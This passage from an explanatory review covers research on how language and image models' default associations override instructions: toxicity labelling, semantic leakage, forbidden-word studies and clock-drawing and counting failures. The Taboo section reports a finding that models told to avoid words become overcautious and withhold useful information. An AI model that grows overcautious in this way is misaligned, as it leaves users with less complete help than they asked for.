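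This average appears to include prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets, but the correct definition alone did no better. It changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, from 80.3% to 82.0%. There were only two possible labels, so every change either corrected an error or created one. The definition therefore corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong. Since 19.7% had been wrong without the definition, its rescue rate was about 33%.

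The models also rated their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. New prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors made with confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90. In a separate test, the researchers continued the conversation for three turns, adding examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. By the third turn, the models had corrected 18.7% of their errors overall, but only 8.5% of the confident ones.

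Even so, the models responded to the definitions. When the researchers supplied a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the share of messages the models labelled positive was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With a broad definition from gaming, it was 13 points too high. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so it didn't show that the definition was wrong for the data.

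To explain why some models suited some definitions better, Casanova and colleagues introduced a measure called definition-specific familiarity. They asked each model to explain toxicity, with questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" They then converted the explanation and the dataset's definition into embeddings and averaged their similarity across six embedding models. A high score means the model's explanation of toxicity is already close to the definition the user wants it to apply.

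This analysis included a sixth dataset, giving 54 combinations of model and dataset. Familiarity correlated positively with accuracy on the initial prompt (0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Three measures of whether the models had memorised the messages showed no positive relationship with accuracy. When the prompt included the correct definition, the correlation with familiarity fell to 0.25, which could be chance. One would expect a weaker correlation if the definition partly made up for a poor initial match. But a more capable model might both write a better explanation and label messages more accurately, so the correlation doesn't establish that familiarity improves accuracy.

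This study counts a model's answer as an error when it disagrees with a human label on a subjective question, which makes ambiguity a serious difficulty. If the label is wrong, a model that confidently keeps its answer is right to do so. Some messages also lack the context needed to judge them. Models' least confident errors were mostly on fragments such as "noob" from game chat, and new prompts seldom corrected those either. The researchers repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce bias in how annotators treat different identity groups, and every rescue rate was still below 50%. That bias therefore probably doesn't explain the low rates, but other kinds of labelling mistakes might.

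Developers may also have deliberately limited how far users can change a model's idea of toxicity. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such a policy from a lack of ability. In their smaller test on detecting irony and subjective language, where a safety policy is less likely to matter, prompts with examples corrected only 45.0% of the initial errors.

### Associations with irrelevant details

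Sometimes a prior interferes with a part of the answer that the user gave no instruction about. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", OpenAI's GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". When a user asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect semantic leakage. A detail in the prompt makes associated words more likely, even where the detail should be irrelevant.

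To measure leakage, they wrote 109 prompts containing such a detail and paired each with a control prompt that left it out. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the output from the prompt with the detail was closer in meaning to that detail than the control output was, with ties counting as half. If the detail had no influence, the rate would be about 50%.

The researchers tested 13 GPT and Llama models using three automatic measures of similarity. Leakage rates were all above 50%, ranging from 61% to 86%. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose also compared outputs, and their judgements gave a rate of 67% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, slightly below the automatic estimates of 71% to 77%. The rates show how often leakage occurs but not how strong it is, so a faint association counts as much as an obvious one. The prompts were also written to provoke leakage, so the rates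 don't estimate how common it is in ordinary use.

Llama models leaked more after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. On one measure, the rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 70% to 78%. Gonen and colleagues suggest that post-training rewards more specific answers, such as "school bus driver" rather than "teacher", but they didn't test this explanation. Llama models also generally leaked more at lower temperatures, which suggests the leaked associations were often among the most probable continuations.

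Ambiguity in the prompts is a strong alternative explanation for leakage. People usually expect neighbouring sentences to be related, so someone completing the sentence about the man who likes yellow might also choose a yellow-themed job. The researchers didn't collect human completions to check this. Blueberry pancakes are also a good recipe for a blue pan, and they don't contradict anything the user asked for. Leakage is therefore better evidence that associations spread through a prompt than that models fail to follow instructions.

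Later studies found leakage in other models. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) reports rates between 61% and 73% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on prompts about colours. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports a lowest rate of 69% for a Llama base model on one set of prompts.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five newer models a word, such as "violin", with the phrase "Your word is", and then asked for a short story. Each model later read pairs of its own stories and chose which one matched a given word. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 chose correctly between 97% and 100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

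Holtzman and West treat this condition as equivalent to semantic leakage, but the instruction is even more ambiguous than the sentence about yellow. A prompt that assigns a word and then requests a story reads like a writing exercise, and a user might well be disappointed if the word didn't influence the story.

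## Does forbidding a word make a model more likely to say it?

Writers of prompting advice often warn that forbidding a word makes a model say it. tianpan.co's *When Your Forbidden List Becomes a Recipe* (2026) attributes this to the model supposedly attending more to the forbidden example than to the "do not" around it. The post says this happens "sometimes 3% of the time, sometimes more" but gives no source. The vendor blog 16x Eval collects complaints, which it acknowledges are anecdotes, from Reddit users whose results got worse as they added more "DO NOT"s. It explains them with a theory from psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear become more likely to think of one.

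Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do, and OpenAI gives similar advice. This seems to fit the idea that forbidding a word can backfire, but a positive instruction can work better simply because it contains more information. A request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" describes the wanted output, while "no markdown" rules out only one kind of output. Anthropic's sample prompts on the same page still use "DO NOT" and "NEVER".

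A prohibition backfires only if the model is more likely to say the word with the prohibition than without it. If a model says "Paris" 44% of the time when told not to, but would have said it 90% of the time otherwise, the prohibition helped even though it often failed.

### Forbidding the obvious answer

Rana made this comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first version of the study had serious errors, such as counting some spellings of a word twice and leaving out the model's chat formatting. Rana reran every experiment for the revised version, and all the figures here come from it.

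Each of the 2,500 prompts had one expected answer, such as "Paris" for "The capital of France is ___". The prompts included idioms, facts, everyday knowledge and some surreal sentences. Rana accepted a prompt only if another language model, which hadn't been shown the expected answer, gave the same word as its best answer. Qwen then answered each prompt in one word, with and without a sentence such as 'Do not use the word "Paris" anywhere in your answer.' Rana collected 16 answers to each prompt with the prohibition, or 40,000 in all.

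Rana's term for the pull of the forbidden word is semantic pressure, written P0. It is the probability that the answer begins with that word when nothing forbids it. Since a model can write "Paris", "paris" or "PARIS", with or without a space in front, the formula adds up the spellings:

P0 = sum over spellings of P(spelling) × P(the word ends there, given the spelling)

The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". P0 is therefore the associative prior for a single word, and violations rose with it:

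| P0 | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to the 40,000 answers:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The probability is about 5% when P0 is 0 (σ(−2.95)), about 17% when P0 is 0.5 (σ(−1.57)), and about 45% when P0 is 1 (σ(−0.19)).

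By the simple sum of log-odds, an instruction of fixed strength should almost always fail against a nearly certain word. The last result is lower than that, probably because the instruction's strength varies so much from prompt to prompt.

### How far the prohibition lowers the word's probability

Rana counts a prompt as a failure if the model, always choosing its most likely next token, uses the forbidden word. Of the 903 prompts with P0 of at least 0.8, 465 were successes and 438 were failures. Forbidding the word lowered its probability by an average of 0.90 in the successes and 0.19 in the failures. These drops differ from those given for the same prompts in the first section, which count only the word's first token. The average drop across all 903 prompts was about 0.56, so forbidding the word greatly reduced its probability on average where the model was most likely to say it.

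Part of the gap between 0.90 and 0.19 comes from the definition of failure, which counts a prompt as failed if the forbidden word is still the most likely answer. Suppose the word's probability starts at 0.95 in two prompts, and the prohibition lowers it to 0.05 in one and 0.80 in the other. The second prompt fails because the word's probability is still high, which also means the drop was small. The definition doesn't fully determine the size of the gap, since a word could fall from 0.95 to 0.40, a large drop, and still be the most likely answer.

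At low pressure, with P0 below 0.2, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.02 in the 942 successes but raised it by 0.41 in the 62 failures. Contrary to Rana's claim, much of this reversal is built into the definition of failure, since a word that starts below 0.2 usually has to become more likely before it can be the model's top answer. The definition doesn't guarantee that any such prompts exist, though, and these 62 are the study's best evidence that naming a word can prime a model to say it. Across all 1,004 low-pressure prompts, the small drops and large rises nearly cancel out, so the prohibition barely changed the word's average probability.

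At least some of these rises may have occurred because the prohibition revealed the answer. The forbidden word was also the answer that another model considered best, so if Qwen gave that word a low probability, it may not have known the answer until the prompt mentioned it. Rana used only two versions of each prompt. Separating the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of mentioning it would require a third version that mentions the word without forbidding it.

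Across the whole study, the prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about 16% of all prompts. These figures count rises of any size, and some may be numerical noise, because running the same prompt in a different batch typically changed a probability by 0.003. In another 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining 33% of failures, it had little effect.

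The attention explanation is weaker, because it can't account for why some prompts failed. Just before answering, Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not", as tianpan.co's account would predict, but this was true of 93% of successes as well as 90% of failures.

### What changes in the last layers

Rana also looked for where in the model successes and failures separate. Qwen has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to earlier layers, shows almost no probability for the forbidden word until layer 22. Without the prohibition, the word's probability then rises in nearly the same way in both groups. With the prohibition, it peaks around layer 25 and then falls in the successes, but keeps rising in the failures.

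Since every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, Rana could estimate how much each part contributed to the word's final logit. In layer 27, on high-pressure prompts, the feed-forward part contributed +9.7 in successes and +12.4 in failures, while attention contributed −1.2 in successes and −0.8 in failures. Both contributions were higher in failures, but the feed-forward difference was about seven times as large. The failure may still originate in earlier layers, because the feed-forward part's output depends on what they pass to it.

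Rana next used activation patching on 250 prompts. She ran each prompt with the prohibition but replaced the residual stream at the answer position, after one chosen layer, with the stream from the run without the prohibition. For layers 0 to 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, replacing the stream after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38, because it removed the suppression. In failures, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, because the stream with the prohibition made the word more likely than the stream without it did.

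The result for layer 27 is less informative than it looks, because the stream after the last layer completely determines the next token. Replacing it reproduces the answer the model would give without the prohibition. The useful finding is that replacing the early stream has no effect. Later layers can still read the prohibition from other positions in the prompt, so most of the prohibition's effect on the answer must enter the stream in the later layers.

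The drop in failures also depends on which prompts Rana patched. They were spread evenly over the five levels of pressure, but 438 of the study's 624 failures were at the highest level. The average therefore gives extra weight to low-pressure failures, in which naming the word had raised its probability. The patching test shows where in the network the prohibition acts, but not why its effect is stronger for some prompts than for others.

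### Playing Taboo

In Rana's task, "Paris" is the only correct one-word answer, so a model can obey only by answering badly. In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using the related words printed on the card, and there are usually many ways to do it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on 194 Italian Taboo cards. They first asked the models to describe the target word, with no mention of the forbidden words, and then asked for a description that avoided them. The table shows the share of descriptions that contained a forbidden word exactly as printed.

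| Model | Words not mentioned | Words forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 55.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | 45.9% | 1.0% |

Violations fell by more than two thirds even in the worst case, although every prompt with a prohibition named all the words on the card, which the game's designers had picked because people think of them first. If naming a word generally made a model say it, violations should have become more common. The instruction also covered other words with the same root, and the share of Gemma's descriptions that contained only that kind of violation fell from 12.3% to 4.6%.

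The study covers two fairly small models and one language, but its task is closer to ordinary requests than Rana's is. Someone can describe a carpenter without the obvious words on the card, just as they can write a good burger recipe without lettuce.

A prohibition can worsen the rest of an answer even when the model obeys it. People guessed the target correctly 23.4% of the time from descriptions written under the prohibition, compared with 38.1% when the program had blocked the words during generation. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model told to avoid certain words becomes overcautious and gives too little information.

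### Rebound after distracting text

In Rana's prompts and on the Taboo cards, the model answers soon after the prohibition. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, put other text between the prohibition and the answer. A typical prompt asks for something about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep" and continues with sentences about cows and pigs. After up to 1,024 tokens of this distracting text, they measured the probability that the next token would be "sheep". They used about 5,000 prompts and nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.

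Researchers report that models "become more likely to output X" after being told not to mention it, an effect they call ironic rebound. In most of the models, the increase peaked at more than 10 bits. Each bit doubles the probability, so X became over 1,000 times more likely.

However, Mann and colleagues compared the word's probability with its probability after the longest distracting texts, which also followed a prohibition, rather than after a prompt that never named the word. Their rebound therefore means that "sheep" is much more likely shortly after someone mentions sheep than hundreds of words later, which is probably true of most words, whether or not they are forbidden. The researchers also defined a score that compares prompts with and without the prohibition. That would be a much better test, but their main results rely on the other measure.

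The abstract also says that rebound intensifies with longer distracting text, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. In all but one combination of model and text type, rebound fell by half within the first quarter of the range of lengths. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. (Each layer has several heads, which carry out attention in parallel.) Most of the model's more than 1,000 heads had almost no effect on the forbidden word, while 15 to 20, mostly in the middle layers, typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. This is causal evidence that particular heads make the forbidden word more likely, but they may do the same for any recently mentioned word.

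### When the word disappears but the topic remains

A model that avoids a forbidden word might still write about things associated with it. If told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, it could write at length about chopping boards. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested for this in Llama-3.1-8B with 17 concepts and 136 writing prompts. To a prompt such as "Describe an arctic environment," they added an instruction to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, an instruction not to mention something unrelated, or nothing.

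With nothing added, 10.0% of the outputs mentioned the concept, and the reported figure with the prohibition is zero. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers say they excluded violations from their analyses of prohibited concepts, and 33 of the 408 outputs are missing from this condition. Even if all 33 were violations, the rate would be about 8%, still no higher than without the prohibition.

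To look for subtler effects, Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how close in meaning each output was to the forbidden concept. Similarity was 0.012 higher with the prohibition than with nothing added, whereas asking for the concept raised it by 0.120. The average difference between the prohibition and nothing added was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the differences (d = 0.23), which is conventionally considered a small effect.

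This drift may have little to do with the forbidden concept. Outputs were even closer to the white bear when the prompt had forbidden something unrelated, such as flowers. That difference was similar in size to the drift but in the opposite direction (d = −0.26). Perhaps any "do not mention" sentence shifts the writing slightly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 12.3% of the outputs in the unrelated condition mentioned the concept outright, which would increase their similarity. Comparing only outputs that never mention it would show whether the difference remains.

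The effect was much larger in the model's internal activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept from these activations. The probes generally gave their highest scores when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower scores when it forbade the concept, and far lower scores when it didn't mention it. The scores also rose when the prohibition described the concept without naming it, for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". But a model can't follow an instruction without processing what it refers to. The scores show that the model has processed the meaning of the prohibition, which is compatible with obeying it.

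In newer models, a forbidden concept can be present internally but fade before it reaches the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked several of Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how strongly their activations matched the pattern for that word. All the models represented the word less when told not to think about it, but most still represented it above the baseline set by other unrelated words. By the final layer, the representation had fallen to that baseline in Claude Opus 4.1 but was still above it in the older Claude 3 models.

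### White bears in people and in models

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues published experiments in which they asked people not to think of a white bear. Trying to suppress the thought could make it come to mind more easily. The usual explanation, as Mann and colleagues summarise it, is that people have to keep checking whether they are thinking of the bear, and each check brings it to mind. Wegner's later work suggested that suppression is most likely to backfire when people are also busy with something else.

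Both a person and a model have to represent the bear to follow the instruction, and that representation can persist longer than the instruction requires. But Wegner's instruction was about thoughts, while most prohibitions in prompts are about words. People who can't stop thinking of a white bear can usually still avoid saying "white bear". When Candussio and colleagues had people describe Taboo cards spontaneously, 82.1% of 39 descriptions avoided both the forbidden words and their relatives. Gemma avoided them on 91.2% of its cards and GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on 97.4%, though the models had a larger set of cards and responded in writing.

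Distraction also affects people and models differently. A second task competes for a person's limited effort, which makes the unwanted thought more likely to intrude. In Mann and colleagues' study, the distracting text only put more text between the prohibition and the answer. The prohibition stayed in the prompt, available to every later layer, and the models' rebound mostly faded as the distracting text grew longer.

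Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that if the strongest version of the analogy holds, forbidding a concept should activate it more than asking for it does. They found that asking for a concept activates it more, except in a few attention heads and some early layers.

### When a prohibition can do harm

In the models and tasks that researchers have compared directly, forbidding a word does not generally make a model more likely to say it. Prohibiting a word made it much less likely to appear when the model would otherwise have used it, and in the game Taboo, prohibitions nearly eliminated violations in two of the three setups.

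Naming a word to forbid it can still make it more likely when the model was unlikely to say it in the first place. A burger recipe will probably include lettuce by default, so "no lettuce" can make lettuce much less likely. Pineapple is already unlikely, so "no pineapple" can hardly reduce its chances further, and it puts the word into the prompt. The same goes for a company that gives its chatbot a long list of banned topics, most of which customers would never have raised. The evidence for this is 62 prompts on one 7-billion-parameter model, and some of those prompts may have given away an answer the model didn't know. It also covers only text, and image models have their own difficulties with negation. Rana suggests describing a forbidden word instead of naming it, but the study didn't test whether this helps.

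## How do the same defaults appear when models draw or read images?

An image model that draws a clock has to put the hands somewhere, even if the prompt doesn't mention a time. It often draws them at ten past ten, presumably because of the watch advertisements mentioned earlier. Clocks are a convenient test of whether a model follows instructions, because anyone can check the hands against the time in the prompt.

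### Clocks that stay at ten past ten

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 image models available through Magnific, a commercial platform. Every prompt asked for three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. The share was 62% for the 32 older models and 69% for the 20 current ones, so newer models haven't lost the default.

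Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One version of the prompt gave the times in digits. Another described where each hand should point, with the minute hand "exactly at the 7" for 2:35. A third kept this description and added a simple drawing of three dials with their hands in the right places.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 | Individual clocks correct |
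|---|---|---|---|
| No time given | no target | 69% | no target |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% | 43% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% | 46% |
| Description plus drawing | 75% | 2% | 83% |

The last row covers only 18 models, because two couldn't accept a drawing. When given the times in digits, those 18 got all three clocks right in 38% of images, so the drawing roughly doubled their success rate. Describing the hands worked no better than giving the time in digits, although Cazzaniga's own prompting method recommends such descriptions.

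Accuracy differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With digits, 34% of images had three correct clocks. Only about 8% would have if every clock had a 43% chance of being right, independently of the others. The figure was higher because a few models nearly always succeeded, while 11 of the 20 never did. The next table shows five of the 20 models, under the names Magnific uses. Each model drew nine images, or 27 clocks, per condition.

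| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time given | Correct images: digits | Correct images: words | Correct images: drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

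Seedream 5 Pro drew nearly every clock at 10:10 when the prompt didn't specify a time, but drew the correct times when the prompt gave them in digits. Its prior for 10:10 is therefore high but not strong, as Douglas and colleagues use the word "strong". MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10 whether or not the prompt specified a time, so its prior is both high and strong.

Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 by default, yet it never drew all three requested times from text alone, so a pull towards 10:10 probably doesn't explain its failures. When the prompt gave the time in digits, the 20 models drew 309 wrong clocks, and only 136 of those (44%) showed 10:10. Most of the rest showed an unrelated time, which looks more like trouble placing the hands.

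In a pilot run, Seedream 4 4K printed the requested times in little date windows on the dials but left all the hands at 10:10. The drawing's success suggests that many models can draw the right hand positions when they don't have to work them out from words. But the drawing may also have made the task easier in another way, because some models copied its flat, plain dials along with the angles of the hands.

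With nine images per condition, the results for single models are rough. A model that scored 0 of 9 could still have a true success rate as high as 28%. The overall pattern is more secure, because Cazzaniga got similar results when he repeated the test on a second platform with 12 of the same models and 18 images per condition. Those models scored 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing, compared with 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific.

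Two AI models read every clock without knowing the requested time, and they agreed on 96% of the clocks in the main study. No person has yet checked a sample of the clocks they agreed on, so any shared mistakes remain in the data. The scoring allowed the minute hand to be off by up to five minutes. Under a stricter limit, the results on Magnific fell to 19% with digits and 17% with words, but only to 69% with the drawing.

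Older open models do much worse. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested Flux.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Under 1% of the clocks these models drew had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position (6 degrees is one minute for the minute hand). The researchers found the same problem with fractions of round objects. For example, a model asked for part of a pizza may draw a whole one or a conventional slice.

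### Changing the laws of nature

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of defaults. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that expects food whenever the farmer appears, until the farmer kills it. The paper's benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios based on school-level physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology.

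Every scenario has three prompts. In an invented example, the factual prompt might ask for ice cubes in a glass of water. The explicit counterfactual prompt would change a law of nature, making ice denser than water, and state the visible result, that the cubes lie at the bottom of the glass. The implicit counterfactual prompt would give only the changed law and leave the model to work out where the cubes go. A model can fail the implicit prompt through poor reasoning, but the explicit prompt states what to draw.

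Two vision-language models, which take images and text as input, scored the pictures from 0 to 1. The table compares Janus-Pro-7B, a small open model, with Nano Banana Pro, a commercial model from Google.

| Model | Judge | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | Gemini-3-Pro | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
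| Nano Banana Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

All 14 models scored lower on counterfactual prompts than on factual ones. Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which gives a model zero on both counterfactual versions of a scenario if its factual picture scores below 0.5. This presumably lowers Janus-Pro-7B's scores more often than Nano Banana Pro's. Gemini-3-Pro might also score pictures from its own model family too generously, but it scored commercial models from other companies about as generously.

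Nano Banana Pro depicts altered laws of physics fairly well but has trouble moving the hands of a clock from their usual position. In Cazzaniga's main test, it drew no fully correct images with the times in digits and only one in nine with the drawing.

Lei and colleagues suggest that models with stronger knowledge of the real world may find it harder to depart from it. They compare two open models, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-dev. FLUX.2-dev scored slightly lower on factual prompts but higher on explicit counterfactual ones. Their other results are evidence against this idea. The commercial models scored highest on both kinds of prompt, and with Qwen as judge, the same open model ranked first among open models on both.

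To test whether familiar names lead models to draw familiar pictures, the researchers rewrote the explicit prompts for ten open models. They kept the altered law but replaced the noun for the key object or attribute with a description. For example, "ice" might become "frozen cubes of water". Scores rose for all ten models, by 0.04 on average. FLUX.2-dev improved the most, from 0.42 to 0.51, while Janus-Pro-7B rose only from 0.30 to 0.31.

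These gains are consistent with some interference from the nouns, but they leave most of the failures unexplained. For three of the models, the gain was no larger than the usual variation between runs with different random noise. A description may also help simply because it adds detail. The researchers didn't check whether rewording the factual prompts would raise those scores too.

In simpler tests by Lei and colleagues, the ten open models did only modestly worse on rare pairs of concepts than on common ones, scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 on 113 rare pairs and between 0.92 and 0.99 on common pairs. The models did far worse at drawing simple symbols that obey a rule, and none scored above 0.61 even when the rule was a normal one. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 with normal rules and 0.52 with altered ones, so its difficulty there can't come mainly from a prior in favour of the normal rule.

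### Conflicts that the prompt doesn't mention

An image model asked for a butterfly in a beehive often draws one on a flower instead, even though a butterfly could easily be inside a beehive. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2026) call this a contextual contradiction in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*. By their definition, concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a third concept C that is incompatible with B. Here A is the butterfly, B is the hive and C is the flower, which the prompt never mentions. A request for a burger without lettuce is a more direct conflict, because the prompt names the thing the model tends to add.

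The researchers looked for these associations in attention maps, which show how strongly each word in the prompt is connected to each region of the picture. For "a howling wolf", the word "howling" was strongly connected to the wolf's mouth and to the moon. For "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" were connected to the area around her hand, but "writing" was connected more strongly, and the woman held a pen. These are selected examples, and a strong connection doesn't prove that a word caused what appears in that region.

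Huberman and colleagues' remedy depends on the order in which a diffusion model builds a picture. The early denoising steps set the layout and the large shapes, and the later steps add detail but can't easily revise them. When they asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the early steps produced a night scene with a moon, and the later steps never turned it into day. When they started with a prompt for a dog and a bird and then switched to the wolf and the bat, the model kept the daytime scene and changed the animals.

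Stage-Aware Prompting automates this. A language model looks for contradictions in a prompt and writes as many as three prompts for successive stages of denoising. For a lion doing a handstand, the image model receives a prompt for a man doing a handstand in steps 1 to 4, a man in a lion costume in steps 5 and 6, and the lion in steps 7 to 50. For a pizza with grapes on it, Huberman and colleagues start with pepperoni, which puts toppings of roughly the right kind in place, and switch to grapes at step 3. The substitute has to suit the layout. When they replaced the bat with a substitute that doesn't fly, the model produced a sitting wolf with bat wings.

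On 100 difficult prompts, the method raised the average score of the open model FLUX.1 [dev] from 44.3 to 62.1, on a scale from 20 to 100. GPT-4o both wrote the staged prompts and scored the pictures, which could bias the scores in the method's favour. But on a sample of 24 prompts, people also judged the method's pictures more faithful to the prompt than ordinary FLUX pictures 81% of the time.

The method doesn't change the image model's weights, and the model works from the full prompt for most of the steps. The model can therefore finish many of these pictures correctly once the layout is right, which suggests that the default caused much of the error in the first few steps. Other failures remained even with suitable prompts for each stage. For instance, the researchers couldn't get FLUX to draw a man jumping into an empty swimming pool.

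### Wine glasses, elephants and four-eared rabbits

Some failures became well known long before anyone measured them carefully. In the most familiar one, image models asked for a glass of wine filled to the brim tended to draw it partly full, as wine glasses usually are in photographs. Cazzaniga mentions this as another default that sometimes no written instruction can change, although the clock study didn't test it. The closest measurement is Güzelant and colleagues' test of fractions, in which only about 20% of older models' pictures were close to the requested amount.

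In another popular example, a model asked to draw a room without an elephant draws one anyway. Rooms hardly ever contain elephants, whereas burgers often contain lettuce, so the likely cause here is the word "elephant" in the prompt. The same thing happened in the text prompts above, where forbidding an improbable word made it more likely. People also cite requests for an image of one pure colour, where a model may add shading, texture or an object. Almost every captioned picture shows something, so a blank one is unusual whatever its colour. These examples circulate mostly as single screenshots, which can't show how often a model fails or whether newer models still do.

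Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has repeated a set of odd image requests since 2022, so some cases can be followed over time. In the second round, described in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024), he asked ChatGPT-4o for a rabbit with four ears. It drew a rabbit with two ears and described it as having four. Davis pointed out the mistake and asked again, but all three attempts failed. Marcus and Davis (2024) concluded in *Don't Ride This Bike!* that image generation had improved only slightly in two years, based on the 17 experiments in that round.

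In a second report under the same title eight months later, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the same 17 requests, again with up to three attempts and an explanation after each mistake. Failures fell from 11 to 4. ChatGPT drew the four-eared rabbit correctly on its first attempt, and also a violin without a bridge, though in 2024 it had included the bridge all three times.

One remaining failure looks like a default. Davis asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings instead of its own, and after three attempts the aeroplane had both kinds. The other failures are less clearly due to priors. ChatGPT eventually removed the wheels from a bicycle but couldn't draw the chain properly, and it drew a cup full of holes that still held coffee. In a new test, it couldn't draw a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned, even though real bicycles are built that way.

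Davis ran each experiment once and was the only judge of the results, so a single success doesn't show that a model is reliable. The July 2025 round is the latest of its kind that Davis lists in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, and image models have changed since then.

### Counting what is in the picture

Newer image generators draw odd bodies well enough for researchers to use the pictures to test vision-language models, which have to say what each picture shows. The model's prior competes with the evidence in the picture, much as a familiar sentence competed with a coded message in McCoy and colleagues' cipher test.

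Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used image generators to add a third leg to birds and a fifth to mammals. They also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar things, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, for example. They then asked five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

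The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy across seven kinds of picture and gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time. When an animal had an extra leg, accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals.

A model that recognises a chicken can answer "two" without counting its legs, so the perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models can count. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered pictures, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, although the parts to be counted were the same. This is better evidence that poor counting isn't the whole problem.

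One of the seven kinds of picture was a grid, invented for the study, in which a single cell broke the pattern. The models often answered as if that cell matched its neighbours, an error that had nothing to do with knowledge from training. The average of 17.05% therefore reflects both defaults from training and a tendency to continue a pattern within the picture.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 554 new pairs of ordinary and altered images on 16 models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but each human answer was the majority choice of 25 people, which is probably more accurate than one person's answer.

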